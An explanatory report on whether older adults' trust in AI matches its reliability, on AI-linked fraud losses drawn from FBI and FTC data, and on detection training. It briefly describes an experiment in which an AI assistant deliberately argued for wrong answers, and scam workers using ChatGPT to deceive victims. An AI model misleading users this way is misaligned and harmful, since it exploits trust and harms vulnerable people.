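Someone can be fond of a companion robot and still doubt its answers about their medicines. How much they should doubt those answers depends on how often the robot is right. Many surveys measure only how much people trust AI, which can't show whether a wrong answer will mislead them.

### Equal trust can have different results

Suppose Ruth and Walter each ask a health assistant 100 questions. It answers 80 correctly, and both accept 80 of its answers. Most of the answers Ruth rejects are wrong. Walter can't tell which answers are wrong, so he rejects 20 at random. A third user, Irene, accepts every answer.

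| User | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Good decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 78 | 2 | 96 |
| Walter | 64 | 16 | 68 |
| Irene | 80 | 20 | 80 |

A good decision means accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one. If a survey asked Ruth and Walter how often they trust the assistant, they would give the same response. Walter accepts answers at exactly the rate the assistant is right, yet he makes fewer good decisions than Irene, who accepts every answer. With wrong answers as the signal, Ruth's sensitivity (d′) is about 3.2 and Walter's is 0.

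To be well calibrated, people therefore need to have the right level of trust on average and to doubt the particular answers that are likely to be wrong.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* calls accepting incorrect advice "misuse" and rejecting correct advice "disuse". Walter makes 16 mistakes of each kind. The woman of 75 might follow a wrong answer about a dose from her pharmacy's AI assistant, or ignore its correct warning that two of her medicines don't mix. Persuading her to trust AI less would make her less likely to take the wrong dose but more likely to ignore the warning. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that users who trusted chatbots more were more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

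Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, and the two do not always match. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) gave people an automated aid for identifying colours. Its accuracy rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. People depended on the aid more when it was more accurate, but the two groups' ratings of trust did not differ, so anyone looking only at the ratings would have concluded that people had not noticed the change.

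Reliance also depends on people's confidence in their own judgement. *Understanding Is Key* describes research with a simulated pasteurisation plant, in which people used unreliable automation when they couldn't manage the plant by hand. A man with poor eyesight might likewise let an app read a pill label although he doubts its accuracy, and he could be right to do so. Someone who would get 60% of answers right alone should rely on an assistant that gets 80% right, but a retired pharmacist who would get 95% right should not.

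### Older research on machines that fail

Before chatbots became common, psychologists studied how trust in other automation varies with age. In *Does the domain of technology impact user trust?*, Pak, Rovira and colleagues (2017) used scenarios about consumer electronics, banking, transport and health, and varied how reliable the technology was. According to Cohn and colleagues, the older adults (average age 71) trusted the automation more than the students (average age 19) did.

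*Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles* (Rovira, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2019) reviews earlier experiments in which older adults tended to trust and depend on imperfect automation too much. One proposed reason is that working memory declines with age. To calibrate their trust, people have to remember a machine's past failures and use them to update their picture of how it behaves.

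Their own study included 86 people aged 18 to 51 and 52 people aged 65 to 87. Participants read eight short stories about someone with a self-driving car. In one, the car takes its owner to the library without trouble. In another, it fails to notice that a small cone marks a closed road, hits several cones and parks itself. After each story, participants rated how much they would trust the car on a scale from 1 to 7.

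The two age groups trusted the car about equally on average, but younger participants cut their trust more when it failed (p = 0.027). The published estimates imply that the difference in trust between success and failure was about half a point smaller in the older group. Rovira and colleagues suggest that older adults may be more complacent about automation. Their evidence for this is mixed, because the younger participants scored higher on a questionnaire that measures complacency. Older participants may also have seen one failure in a story as weak evidence about a car.

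People can react weakly to a technology's failures and still dislike it in general. In an opinion survey that Rovira and colleagues cite, 41% of older adults said they would be very concerned about riding in self-driving vehicles if no others were available, compared with 21% of younger adults. Older adults look too distrustful in a survey like this, even though they looked too slow to lose trust when tested in the experiment.

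*Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024) reports a similar pattern with a real robot that feeds people. Older adults' ratings did not change significantly after it made errors. When they talked about whether they would buy or use one, 83% of their comments were about things other than its performance, while 48% of younger participants' comments cited performance and errors. The study had only 18 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate drop in the older group's trust.

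The failures in both studies were easy to see, but a chatbot's wrong answer can look just like a right one. A user has to notice the mistake before it can affect their trust.

### Surveys don't show that older people trust chatbots too much

Besides rating how human-like a simulated chatbot seemed, participants in Cohn and colleagues' survey rated its overall trustworthiness and the accuracy of each answer:

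| Generation | Age | Overall trustworthiness | Accuracy of individual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gen Z | 18 to 26 | Below average | Below average |
| Millennials | 27 to 42 | About average | Above average |
| Gen X | 43 to 57 | Above average | Above average |
| Baby Boomers | 58 to 77 | About average | Below average |

Gen Z trusted the system least and Gen X trusted it most. Baby Boomers' odds of giving a higher accuracy rating were about 20% lower than average, even though they rated the system as more human-like than average.

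The researchers had chosen only accurate answers, so Baby Boomers and Gen Z were, if anything, slightly too sceptical. But the survey can't measure calibration, because someone who accepts everything, as Irene does, would have looked like the best judge.

One measure of trust did rise with age. Participants marked four statements as true or false: that the system was unbiased, honest and knowledgeable, and that it acted in their best interest. The total, which the researchers call "emotional trust", increased by only about 0.06 points out of four for roughly every 18 years of age. The four answers also didn't agree closely with one another. Their internal consistency, which measures this agreement, was 0.47, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. When Cohn and colleagues analysed the statements separately, none showed an age difference that remained after they controlled for education,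 race, ethnicity and gender.

Older participants were more likely than younger ones to say they would check answers about health and medication against another source, but less likely to say they would check answers about cooking, travel and careers. This seems sensible, since a wrong answer about a medicine can do far more harm than a wrong answer about a recipe. But participants were only reporting their intentions, which may not match what they would do at home.

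Other research also gives little reason to assume that older people rely on AI too much, and under-use may be the more common problem for many of them. *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, among 521 people who had used a language model, younger people reported feeling closer to these models and relying on them more. *Conversational Agents for Older Adults' Health* (An, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 papers and found that older adults mostly showed low acceptance of health chatbots and voice assistants. Their reasons included inconsistent benefits, privacy concerns and fear of losing independence.

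### What happens when the AI is wrong

An experiment can test whether people's trust in AI matches its reliability only if some of the AI's answers are wrong. The ideal experiment would give younger and older adults the same mixture of right and wrong advice about medicines, savings or suspicious messages, and record which answers each group accepted.

*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) came close to answering this question. The researchers showed 205 people answers with explanations from a language model. Most of the answers were wrong, but had explanations designed to make them convincing. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7.

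People aged 18 to 24 trusted right answers only 0.14 points more than wrong ones. The difference was about 0.6 points for people aged 45 to 64 and 1.07 points for those aged 65 and over. Older participants were therefore better at telling good answers from bad ones, and they reported relying more on their own knowledge and less on the explanation. But the oldest group was small, so a few sceptical people could have strongly affected its average. The researchers measured trust but did not measure whether anyone acted on the advice.

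How well trust matched accuracy also depended on the subject. With all ages combined, participants trusted wrong answers more than right ones in medicine and health (5.10 vs. 4.76) and in business (5.07 vs. 4.56). In mathematics and logic, they trusted wrong answers much less than right ones (3.95 vs. 4.98). The age comparison combines all subjects, so older participants' advantage could be smaller for questions about health or money.

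*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) reports a less reassuring result. In the study, 56 students aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83 each judged two moral dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five from a runaway trolley. One dilemma involved pulling a switch, and the other involved pushing a man off a footbridge. Participants then read aloud an argument from GPT-4o for the view opposite to their own and judged again.

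In the switch dilemma, 39% of older participants and 23% of younger ones changed sides, compared with 41% and 32% in the footbridge dilemma. The overall age difference in changing sides could be due to chance (p = 0.08), although older participants' ratings moved significantly further in the switch dilemma. Among older participants, those who changed sides in the footbridge dilemma scored lower on most of the cognitive tests.

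General trust in AI was similar in both age groups and did not predict who changed sides. In the switch dilemma, people who were less confident in their first judgement were more likely to change sides. An AI might therefore sway an unsure person who doesn't especially trust it. But only 12% of the older participants had used a language model before, compared with 84% of the younger ones, so the AI's novelty may have made it more persuasive. No participants judged the dilemmas again without an argument, or with one from a person, so the study can't show how much of the change was due to the AI. The dilemmas also have no right answer, so changing sides was not necessarily a mistake.

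Studies of AI advice about scams measure whether people like the advice more than whether they can spot its errors. In *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026), trust in AI safety advice rose from 3.89 to 4.60 out of 5 after people tried a scam-detection tool. The researchers are suspicious of this result because no participant's rating fell. Some participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (2025) found that people who were better at recognising scams also found AI advice more helpful, so the people who most need the advice may find it less helpful.

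### Feedback makes a large difference

Young adults' trust in AI can also be a poor match for its reliability. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked people questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant. In the first two experiments, the participants were students aged about 21 on average, and the assistant was GPT-4.5.

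In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The researchers then checked whether the participant had switched to its answer.

When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the assistant that had always been right persuaded them 38% of the time and the one that had always been wrong 48%, so participants showed no sign of learning which assistant to trust.

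Even feedback did not fully protect people who were unsure. In the first experiment, the last question was one the student had felt unsure about, and an assistant that had already made four errors still changed the student's mind 61% of the time. Students could tell that this assistant was often wrong, but not whether it was making honest mistakes or following instructions to mislead them.

Everyday questions often come without this kind of feedback. Someone who takes a chatbot's advice about a supplement may never learn whether it was right, because she might have felt better anyway. She can't rely on general statistics either. *Are older adults using ChatGPT for medical advice?*, a survey of Americans aged 50 and over, cites a review in which 88% of studies of language models in medicine found some incorrect or incomplete output. That is the share of studies that found any such output,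 not the share of answers that were wrong, and models have improved since many such studies were done. A person who had good reason to distrust a chatbot in 2023 may now be too sceptical of later versions.

### Some features improve calibration, others only change trust

A chatbot can also give clues to its reliability by showing its reasoning or stating how certain it is. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found that transparency about an automated aid helped people use it more accurately, but information about the aid's confidence did not.

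*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes earlier research in which explanations of individual predictions had no noticeable effect on calibration, and a study in which overstating an AI's confidence made people's final decisions more accurate. In the example of Walter and Irene, this can happen if the assistant is usually right and Walter can't spot its errors. Anything that makes him accept more answers will then improve his results, but he will be no better at recognising a dangerous answer.

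Explanations are especially unhelpful when they leave something out. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) measured how often people missed a flaw in an AI's reasoning and still reported high trust or agreement. This happened in 35% to 42% of cases when the reasoning left something out, but in only 9% to 14% when it contained a contradiction or an invented claim. A patient reading about a painkiller might notice two conflicting doses, but not a missing warning about kidney disease.

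Sources can also mislead. In an experiment by Fan and colleagues, people kept the most trust in wrong answers when the explanation sounded like a neutral expert and cited studies or statistics. The researchers propose software that checks each citation and labels it as verified or unverifiable, but they haven't tested it. Labels may have little effect on users' overall opinion of a chatbot. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), indicators of how factual an answer was did not affect whether people would recommend the chatbot, though willingness to recommend it doesn't measure whether trust matches reliability.

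A chatbot's tone can affect how well people's trust matches its reliability. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) tested chatbots with different personas on community health workers in India. In clear-cut cases, workers using a chatbot that sounded like the health department trusted 90.5% of its correct advice and followed only 9.1% of its incorrect advice. They preferred a chatbot that sounded like a friendly colleague, but were more likely to accept its advice uncritically. The workers had relevant knowledge, so an official tone might not protect a patient who has none.

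Warmth also raised ratings of trust and reliance in Mathur and colleagues' study of a voice assistant called Robin. The participants, who were 66 on average, did not rate a warm Robin as more intelligent than a blunt one that cited the same facts. In emergencies, they also preferred explanations based on current sensor readings to those based on past conversations, rating them about a quarter of a point higher out of five for trust. For routine reminders, the source made no difference. These preferences could help designers make useful alerts more acceptable, but the researchers did not vary how reliable Robin was, and a warm explanation might make people trust a false alarm as much as a real one.

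A synthetic voice can have a similar effect. Participants in Cohn and colleagues' survey rated answers as more accurate when they both heard and read them than when they only read the same words. This was true at every age.

Letting people contact a person, such as a pharmacist, might help more than any of these features, because a pharmacist can give the feedback that Jones and colleagues' participants needed. The studies described here don't show whether this option makes people's trust better match the AI's reliability. That probably depends on whether people ask for help with the answers most likely to be wrong. Walter can't tell which those are, so he might need a system that refers all questions about doses to a pharmacist.

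## How much do older adults lose to fraud because they fail to spot an AI?

The amount is unknown because no agency records whether a victim was dealing with an AI, or whether recognising it would have prevented the loss. Official figures show how much older people report losing and how often they mention AI in those reports, which is much weaker evidence.

According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), people aged 60 and over filed 201,266 complaints about online crime with the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) in 2025. They reported losing $7.75 billion, 59% more than the year before. Insurance Journal (2025) reported losses of nearly $5 billion for 2024. Some news reports, including HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*, give the rise in losses as 37%, but that is the rise in the number of complaints.

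The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, has a lower total. People aged 60 and over reported losing about $3 billion to fraud in 2025, up from $2.4 billion in 2024 and $600 million in 2020 (Rijo, 2026, *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress*). The two totals come from different sets of complaints, but adding them could count some losses twice because a victim can complain to both agencies. Only about 46% of the people who reported fraud to the FTC gave an age, so its $3 billion leaves out many older victims.

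### What complaints about AI can show

The FBI published AI figures for older complainants for the first time in its 2025 report:

| | All ages | 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| All complaints | 1,008,597 | 201,266 |
| Complaints that mention AI | 22,364 (2.2%) | 3,143 (1.6%) |
| All reported losses | $20.9 billion | $7.7 billion |
| Losses in complaints that mention AI | $893 million (4.3%) | $352 million (4.5%) |

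Older people who mentioned AI in their complaints lost an average of about $112,000, compared with $38,500 for all older complainants. This doesn't show that AI increases losses, because investment scams account for 71% of the money lost in AI-related complaints from all ages, and these scams cause large losses with or without AI. Older victims of investment scams lost an average of about $208,000.

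The FBI labels a complaint "AI Related" if it contains any reference to artificial intelligence. The label therefore covers a complaint from someone who only guessed that a caller was a machine, and it would cover one from someone who bought shares in a fake AI company from a human salesman. It also covers advertisements with AI-made videos of celebrities, which are not conversations. The count is also a little uncertain, because the FBI reports 7,623 complaints involving both AI and cryptocurrency in one table and 8,712 in another.

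The label also misses every victim who dealt with an AI and never realised it. The FBI concludes that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved, because losses in investment complaints mentioning AI came to $632 million, while all investment losses came to more than $8 billion. That gap is weak evidence by itself, since it would also appear if most investment scams used no AI. But the scam workers whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 onwards all used ChatGPT every day, and few of their victims could have known.

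Some victims don't know they are being defrauded, so they can't report the fraud or say whether a chatbot was involved. Through Operation Level Up, FBI and Secret Service agents look for people who are in the middle of a cryptocurrency investment scam and warn them. In 2025 they warned 3,780 people, 78% of whom didn't know they were being scammed. Discovering the fraud also doesn't show victims whether they were talking to an AI. In the week-long WhatsApp study, participants identified the AI only once they knew there was one.

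The older woman whose supposed grandson needs a lawyer would have the same trouble. She would discover the fraud when she next spoke to her real grandson, but unless she had recorded the call, she couldn't tell whether she had heard a voice clone or a young man crying. Insurance Journal describes a similar case in the writer's town, where a criminal demanded a ransom from a parent while a child's distressed voice, apparently made with AI, could be heard in the background.

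Calls like these account for very little of the recorded losses. The FBI puts losses to "distress" scams, in which a criminal imitates a loved one in trouble, at just over $5 million for all ages in 2025. Older people alone reported losing $413 million to criminals posing as government officials and just over $1 billion to fake technical support. The distress figure is probably too low, because IC3 mainly handles internet crime and families may not think of a phone call as internet crime. But actual distress losses would have to be about 80 times the recorded figure to match the losses from government impersonation.

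### Most fraud never reaches the statistics

The FTC estimates that older adults actually lost between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion to fraud in 2025, according to Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026). Novak's *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans* (2026) gives the lower figure as $13.5 billion. The upper estimate is about nine times the lower one.

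The FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025), which uses data from 2024, estimates true losses by dividing reported losses by the share of victims who complain. To find that share, an FTC economist compared customer records from nine fraud cases with the complaints the agency received about the same companies. Only 2% of victims had complained in cases where the average loss was below $1,000, and 6.7% had done so where it was higher. If victims report 2% of small losses, for example, the real total is 50 times the reported total.

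None of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more, so nobody knows how many of the largest losses go unreported. The lower estimate assumes that victims report all of them, and the upper estimate assumes that they report 6.7%. The table works through the sums for older adults from the FTC's rounded figures:

| Size of loss | Reported by all ages | Older adults' share | Older adults' true losses, lower estimate | Older adults' true losses, upper estimate |
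|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | $154 million | 22% | $1.7 billion | $1.7 billion |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | $791 million | 28% | $3.3 billion | $3.3 billion |
| $10,000 or more | $11.8 billion | 43% | $5.1 billion | about $76 billion |

The columns add up to about $10 billion and $81 billion, close to the FTC's 2024 range of $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion. Almost all the difference comes from one untested assumption about large losses. The lower estimate is very cautious, since some people who lose their savings surely tell nobody. The upper estimate assumes someone who loses $300,000 is no more likely to complain than someone who loses $2,000, which seems unlikely.

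Dividing the $352 million by a reporting rate would not give the true figure for AI-assisted fraud, because its victims may complain more or less often than other fraud victims, and the share who recognise the AI is unknown.

### Younger adults lose money more often, older adults lose more of it

The FTC's 2024 data confirm that people aged 18 to 59 were more likely than people aged 60 and over to report losing money to fraud. Older adults filed far more reports about scams that cost them nothing. About 74% of their fraud reports involved no loss, the same percentage as in Rijo's figures for 2025.

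The FTC suggests that older adults may be better at avoiding a loss when they meet a scam, or more willing to report one that failed. Greater willingness to report failed scams would explain their extra reports without a loss, but not their lower rate of reports with one. The lower rate could mean that older people fall for fewer scams, meet fewer of them (they shop less online, for instance) or are more ashamed to admit a loss. We can't tell which from complaints, but the complaints are evidence against the common view that older people are the easiest victims of every kind of fraud.

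When older people do lose money, they lose more. The median loss they reported to the FTC in 2024 was $900, and for people of 80 and over it was $1,650. The FBI's figures for 2025 show the average loss per complaint rising with every age group:

| Age | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20s | 112,069 | $563 million | about $5,000 |
| 30s | 153,293 | $1.7 billion | about $11,000 |
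| 40s | 167,066 | $3.0 billion | about $18,000 |
| 50s | 124,820 | $3.7 billion | about $30,000 |
| 60 and over | 201,266 | $7.7 billion | about $38,500 |

Losses rise steadily from the twenties onwards, which looks more like the growth of savings over a working life than a weakness that appears at 60. Novak notes that Baby Boomers, who are now about 62 to 80, hold roughly half of American wealth. A criminal gets more from emptying a retiree's account than a student's, even if both victims made the same mistake.

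Of the older people who reported a loss to the FTC in 2025, 6% had lost $100,000 or more, and they accounted for 70% of the money lost, Inland News Today reports. There were 6,769 of them, up from 1,136 in 2020. Any safeguard meant to reduce the total has to work for these people. Their scams often last for weeks and involve several payments, so recognising a synthetic voice in the first minute of a call may not help them much.

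The kinds of fraud that people report losing money to also vary with age. Adjusted for population, older adults in 2024 were five times as likely as younger adults to report losing money to a technical support scam and nearly three times as likely to report losing it to a fake prize or lottery. They were also 39% more likely to report a loss to a romance scam and 36% more likely to report one to government impersonation. They were less likely to report losses to investment scams, job scams and online shopping fraud, but investment scams still took more of their money than any other kind.

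### A loss takes several steps

A criminal gets an older person's money only if the person is contacted, believes the story, does what the criminal asks and makes a payment that nobody reverses. Recognising an AI can help the person doubt the story, but it does little at the other steps, where the loss can also be prevented.

Older adults reported losing more money in 2024 to scams that began on social media than to scams that began any other way, but among people aged 80 and over, scams that began with phone calls caused the largest losses by a wide margin. Among all older adults, the median loss was $2,210 for scams that began with a call and $650 for those that began on social media. An investment scam that starts with an advertisement may never involve a voice. Detecting synthetic voices therefore matters most for the oldest group, who are almost entirely missing from the voice experiments.

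FTC staff telephone older people who have lost money to criminals posing as the FTC. The victims often say they obeyed because they thought the caller worked for a federal agency or the police. They were wrong about who the caller was, and a human can tell that lie as easily as a machine. FTC staff can then find it hard to convince these victims that they really are from the FTC.

The same victims say that threats of legal action made them act before they had time to think or ask a relative. Someone rushed like this may not wonder whether the caller is an AI. Even if she does, she may believe that a government agency uses automated calls, and pay anyway.

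Older people lose the most money to fraud through bank transfers and cryptocurrency. People aged 60 and over reported losing $4.3 billion to the FBI in complaints involving cryptocurrency, more than half of their total reported losses. They also filed nearly half of all complaints involving cryptocurrency machines, which take cash and send it on as digital currency, and reported two-thirds of the money lost that way ($257 million of $389 million).

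Reporting fraud quickly can sometimes save the money. In one case the FTC describes, an older person answered an email that claimed to come from the FTC and wired $75,000, then quickly realised the mistake. The FBI's recovery team contacted the receiving bank, which froze the full amount. In 2025 this team handled 642 cases with victims aged 60 and over and froze about half of the $65 million at stake. But $65 million is less than 1% of what older people reported losing, and a freeze does not by itself return the money. Unless a bank reimburses them, most victims probably never get their money back.

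A case from Missouri shows how a fraud can succeed without anyone having to pass for human. In March 2025, an older person buying a property got an email with instructions to wire more than $1.3 million. It seemed to come from the title company handling the sale, but the bank account belonged to someone else. A chatbot or a person could have written the email, or the criminal could have taken one written by the title company and changed only the account number. The buyer needed to check where the money was going, and knowing who wrote the email would not have revealed that. The FBI's team had the account frozen in time. Its owner was the victim of another scam and had been told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong.

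### How much could better detection save?

An invented example can show how the steps combine. Suppose criminals contact 100,000 older people, and the following rates apply:

| Step | Invented rate | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Contacted | | 100,000 |
| Stay in the conversation | 20% | 20,000 |
| Believe the story | 25% | 5,000 |
| Agree to pay | 40% | 2,000 |
| Payment goes through | 80% | 1,600 |

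If each of these 1,600 people pays $10,000 and the group gets back 10% of the money, the loss is $14.4 million.

Suppose also that an AI interlocutor carries out a quarter of the scams, that it succeeds as often as a human criminal does, and that every victim takes it for a person. AI then accounts for $3.6 million of the loss. Now a training course teaches half of those victims to recognise the machine, and 80% of the people who recognise it refuse to pay. The saving is:

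$3.6 million × 0.5 × 0.8 = $1.44 million, or 10% of the total loss

The other 90% remains, mostly because the criminal was human. The next table repeats the calculation for different shares of AI, and compares it with a bank that stops a quarter of the payments that now go through:

| Change | AI in 5% of losses | AI in 25% | AI in 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims recognise half of the AI systems | 2% saved | 10% saved | 30% saved |
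| Victims recognise every AI system | 4% saved | 20% saved | 60% saved |
| The bank stops a quarter of payments | 25% saved | 25% saved | 25% saved |

Under these assumptions, even detecting every AI saves less money than the bank does if AI is involved in less than about 31% of losses. The bank prevents the same share of losses whether the caller is a person or an AI. None of these rates is a real-world estimate, and a bank that stops a quarter of fraudulent payments would also delay some legitimate ones.

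The result depends heavily on the assumption that 80% of people refuse to pay once they recognise an AI. This is reasonable when scammers use the AI to impersonate a grandson, but doubtful when they use it to impersonate a bank, because real banks also use automated assistants. If only 30% refused, the saving in the first calculation would fall from 10% to under 4%.

Training could also increase losses to human criminals. Suppose trained people feel reassured when a caller turns out to be human, and human criminals take 10% more money as a result. Human criminals caused $10.8 million of the original loss, so this would add $1.08 million and cancel three-quarters of the benefit of training. No study has measured whether this effect exists or how large it is. Criminals might also respond to training by going back to human callers.

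The same formula gives a rough range for real losses. If AI interlocutors were behind exactly the $352 million in older people's AI-related complaints, and 80% of victims would have refused to pay had they known they were talking to a machine, perfect detection would have saved about $280 million in 2025. That is under 4% of the losses older people reported to the FBI. If AI interlocutors were behind half of those reported losses, perfect detection would have saved about $3.1 billion at the same refusal rate. Current data can't show which estimate is closer to the truth.

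Failing to spot an AI also accounts for only part of the losses that AI adds to fraud. The FBI says that criminals use AI to generate thousands of different conversations quickly. A victim might lose money only because AI let a human criminal write to her in good English, and being able to spot an AI would not have protected her, because she was dealing with a person.

### Who is most at risk?

Complaint figures cover only people who complain, so researchers have also tested older people with imitation scams. *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* (Yu, Mottola and colleagues, 2023) reports the most informative of these tests, from Rush University in Chicago. The researchers invented a government agency and contacted 644 people in a long-running study of ageing. The participants, whose average age was about 85, got letters, emails and phone calls from a live agent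 about a supposed problem with their benefits.

About 68% did not engage. Another 15% engaged but voiced doubts, and 16% engaged without showing scepticism. Those who voiced doubts had the best cognitive scores and the most financial knowledge of the three groups, so talking to a suspicious caller isn't necessarily a sign of confusion. Those who showed no scepticism had the lowest awareness of scams.

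The agent was a person, so even a perfect detector of AI voices would not have protected any of these participants. The 16% also doesn't measure how many would have lost their savings, because the researchers took no money and a real criminal would still have had to get a payment through. No younger people took part, and the participants were volunteers used to hearing from researchers, so they may have been more trusting than their neighbours. Still, roughly one in six of these very old people accepted an invented agency without question, in a test much closer to everyday fraud than a quiz about recorded voices.

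In a smaller test, 12 of 108 older volunteers clicked links in AI-written scam emails. The test included no younger group or human-written emails for comparison.

Vulnerability to scams may be an early sign of cognitive decline. Boyle, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Scam Awareness Related to Incident Alzheimer Dementia and Mild Cognitive Impairment*, followed 935 older people who did not have dementia at the start. Those with low awareness of scams were more likely to develop Alzheimer's dementia or mild cognitive impairment. The brain changes that lead to dementia may affect judgement before they affect memory tests. If so, some people become easier to deceive while they still seem well to themselves and their families, and they would pass the screening questions that most detection studies use.

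The FTC's data may have the same problem. In 2024, someone other than the victim filed about 16% of the reports for victims aged 80 and over, a far higher share than for any younger group. The median loss in those reports was $6,000, compared with $1,650 for the age group as a whole. Relatives may step in mainly when a loss is large, or people who can't file for themselves may lose more. An impaired person with no relatives nearby might lose just as much and never appear in the figures.

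Loneliness also seems to make older adults more vulnerable to fraud. Lichtenberg, Stickney and Paulson (2013), in *Is Psychological Vulnerability Related to the Experience of Fraud in Older Adults?*, used data from the Health and Retirement Study, a national survey of older Americans. Among people who were both the most depressed and the least satisfied with their social lives, 14% reported having been defrauded, compared with about 4% of everyone else. Fraud can also make its victims depressed and withdrawn, so the comparison probably exaggerates the effect of loneliness. But the scam workers said they prefer lonely people with savings, which suggests that at least some of the effect is real.

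Cognitive decline and loneliness affect more than the ability to recognise an AI. A man with early dementia may forget his daughter's warning by the time the phone rings, and a lonely widow may suspect that her online friend is a chatbot but keep writing because she enjoys the messages. Both would also be at risk from a human criminal. In the Rush trial, people who knew the least about scams were the most vulnerable to deception, but nobody has yet tested whether they are also the worst at recognising an AI.

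## Do training, warnings and verification habits protect older people?

Most advice about AI and fraud relies on older people to protect themselves. They can learn to recognise an AI or a scam, or check a caller's story another way, for instance by hanging up and ringing a number they already have. These are user-dependent safeguards, which work only if the targeted person notices, remembers or does something. Researchers have tested scam education in several large trials, but some of the most popular advice has never been tested in a trial.

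### Learning to spot an AI

Short lessons can help people recognise AI-generated images. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, randomly gave 1,200 Americans either no lesson or one of five: written tips, the same tips with example pictures, a game, practice with feedback, or an explanation of how image generators work. The lessons improved recognition of fakes by up to 13 percentage points and, unlike some earlier lessons, did not make people doubt real photographs more.

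Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, trained people to recognise faces made by five image generators. Lessons about one generator's typical flaws usually helped more than general lessons. Of the 524 participants, 342 took another test five months later, and their accuracy had not fallen significantly. However, the lessons may not apply to generators released after the training.

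The gains for video and voice look smaller. Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling the Mind Twice*, had 110 people judge 40 videos from the FakeAVCeleb collection, then judge the same videos again with corrective feedback. Accuracy rose from 63.3% to 68.0%, though some of that gain could come from remembering particular clips. Participants also overestimated their accuracy by about 12 points.

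In Müller and Choong's voice game, players learned the right answer after every clip. They got 67% right in their first five rounds, while those who had played more than 15 rounds got 71%, and practice stopped helping after about 20 rounds. Weaker players may have quit sooner, in which case practice helped even less than the difference between these figures. Sun and colleagues describe another voice experiment, in English and Mandarin, in which hearing examples of deepfakes beforehand helped only slightly.

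None of these experiments was designed to study older adults, and no published trial appears to have tested whether training helps them recognise voice clones. Older listeners could gain more than younger ones because they are less accurate to begin with. But if they miss synthetic voices partly because they hear prosody less well, advice to listen for unnatural intonation may not help them.

### Tips about glitches go out of date

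To prepare their lessons, Guo and colleagues looked for visible flaws in 100 faces from each generator. The table shows how common some of the flaws were in four of the five:

| Flaw | StyleGAN2 (2020) | StyleGAN3 (2021) | Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number or shape of teeth | 1–20% | 20–50% | None | None |
| Strange skin patterns | 1–20% | Over 50% | Over 50% | None |
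| Hair merging into the skin | 20–50% | Over 50% | 20–50% | 1–20% |
| Hair that looks too smooth | None | None | 20–50% | 20–50% |

Someone who learned in 2021 to check a face's teeth would have found nothing wrong with them in any of the GPT-5 images, and might have taken that as a sign that the faces were real. Newer images were not always harder to recognise, because new generators had different flaws. But a person looking at a picture doesn't know which generator made it, so she can't know which flaws to look for.

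Advice about scam messages has the same problem. In *The Scammers' Psychological Warfare*, a review of fraud research, Hanoch, Wood and colleagues (2026) note that AI has removed clues such as spelling mistakes.

### A thousand phone calls

Even a good listener will mostly suspect real people if few callers are AI systems. Suppose a woman gets 1,000 calls, 20 of them from an AI. She recognises 80% of the AI voices and wrongly suspects 20% of the human ones:

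| | AI callers | Human callers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She suspects an AI | 16 | 196 | 212 |
| She believes the caller is human | 4 | 784 | 788 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

She catches 16 AI callers and misses four, but she also suspects 196 real people. Only about one in 13 of the callers she suspects is an AI. When something is rare, even a fairly accurate test can produce more false alarms than correct detections, which is known as the base-rate problem.

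Actual listeners would probably do worse. If she were as accurate as Müller and Choong's players (71% on fakes and 64% on real recordings), she would catch 14 AI callers and wrongly suspect 352 real people, so only about one in 26 of her suspicions would be right.

A warning could make her more suspicious without making her better at telling AI voices from human ones. If she became suspicious enough to catch 19 of the 20 AI callers, she would also suspect about 475 of the 980 human callers. To catch 16 AI callers and be right in half of her suspicions, she could wrongly suspect only 16 humans. That would take a sensitivity (d′) of about 3, compared with 1.7 in the original example and roughly 0.9 for the players in the voice game. The gains from training so far are far too small to reach that level.

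The results depend on how common AI callers are. If an AI made 300 of the 1,000 calls, 63% of her suspicions would be right. But many of those 300 might come from pharmacies, clinics and delivery firms, so recognising the AI would help her less in deciding whether to hang up.

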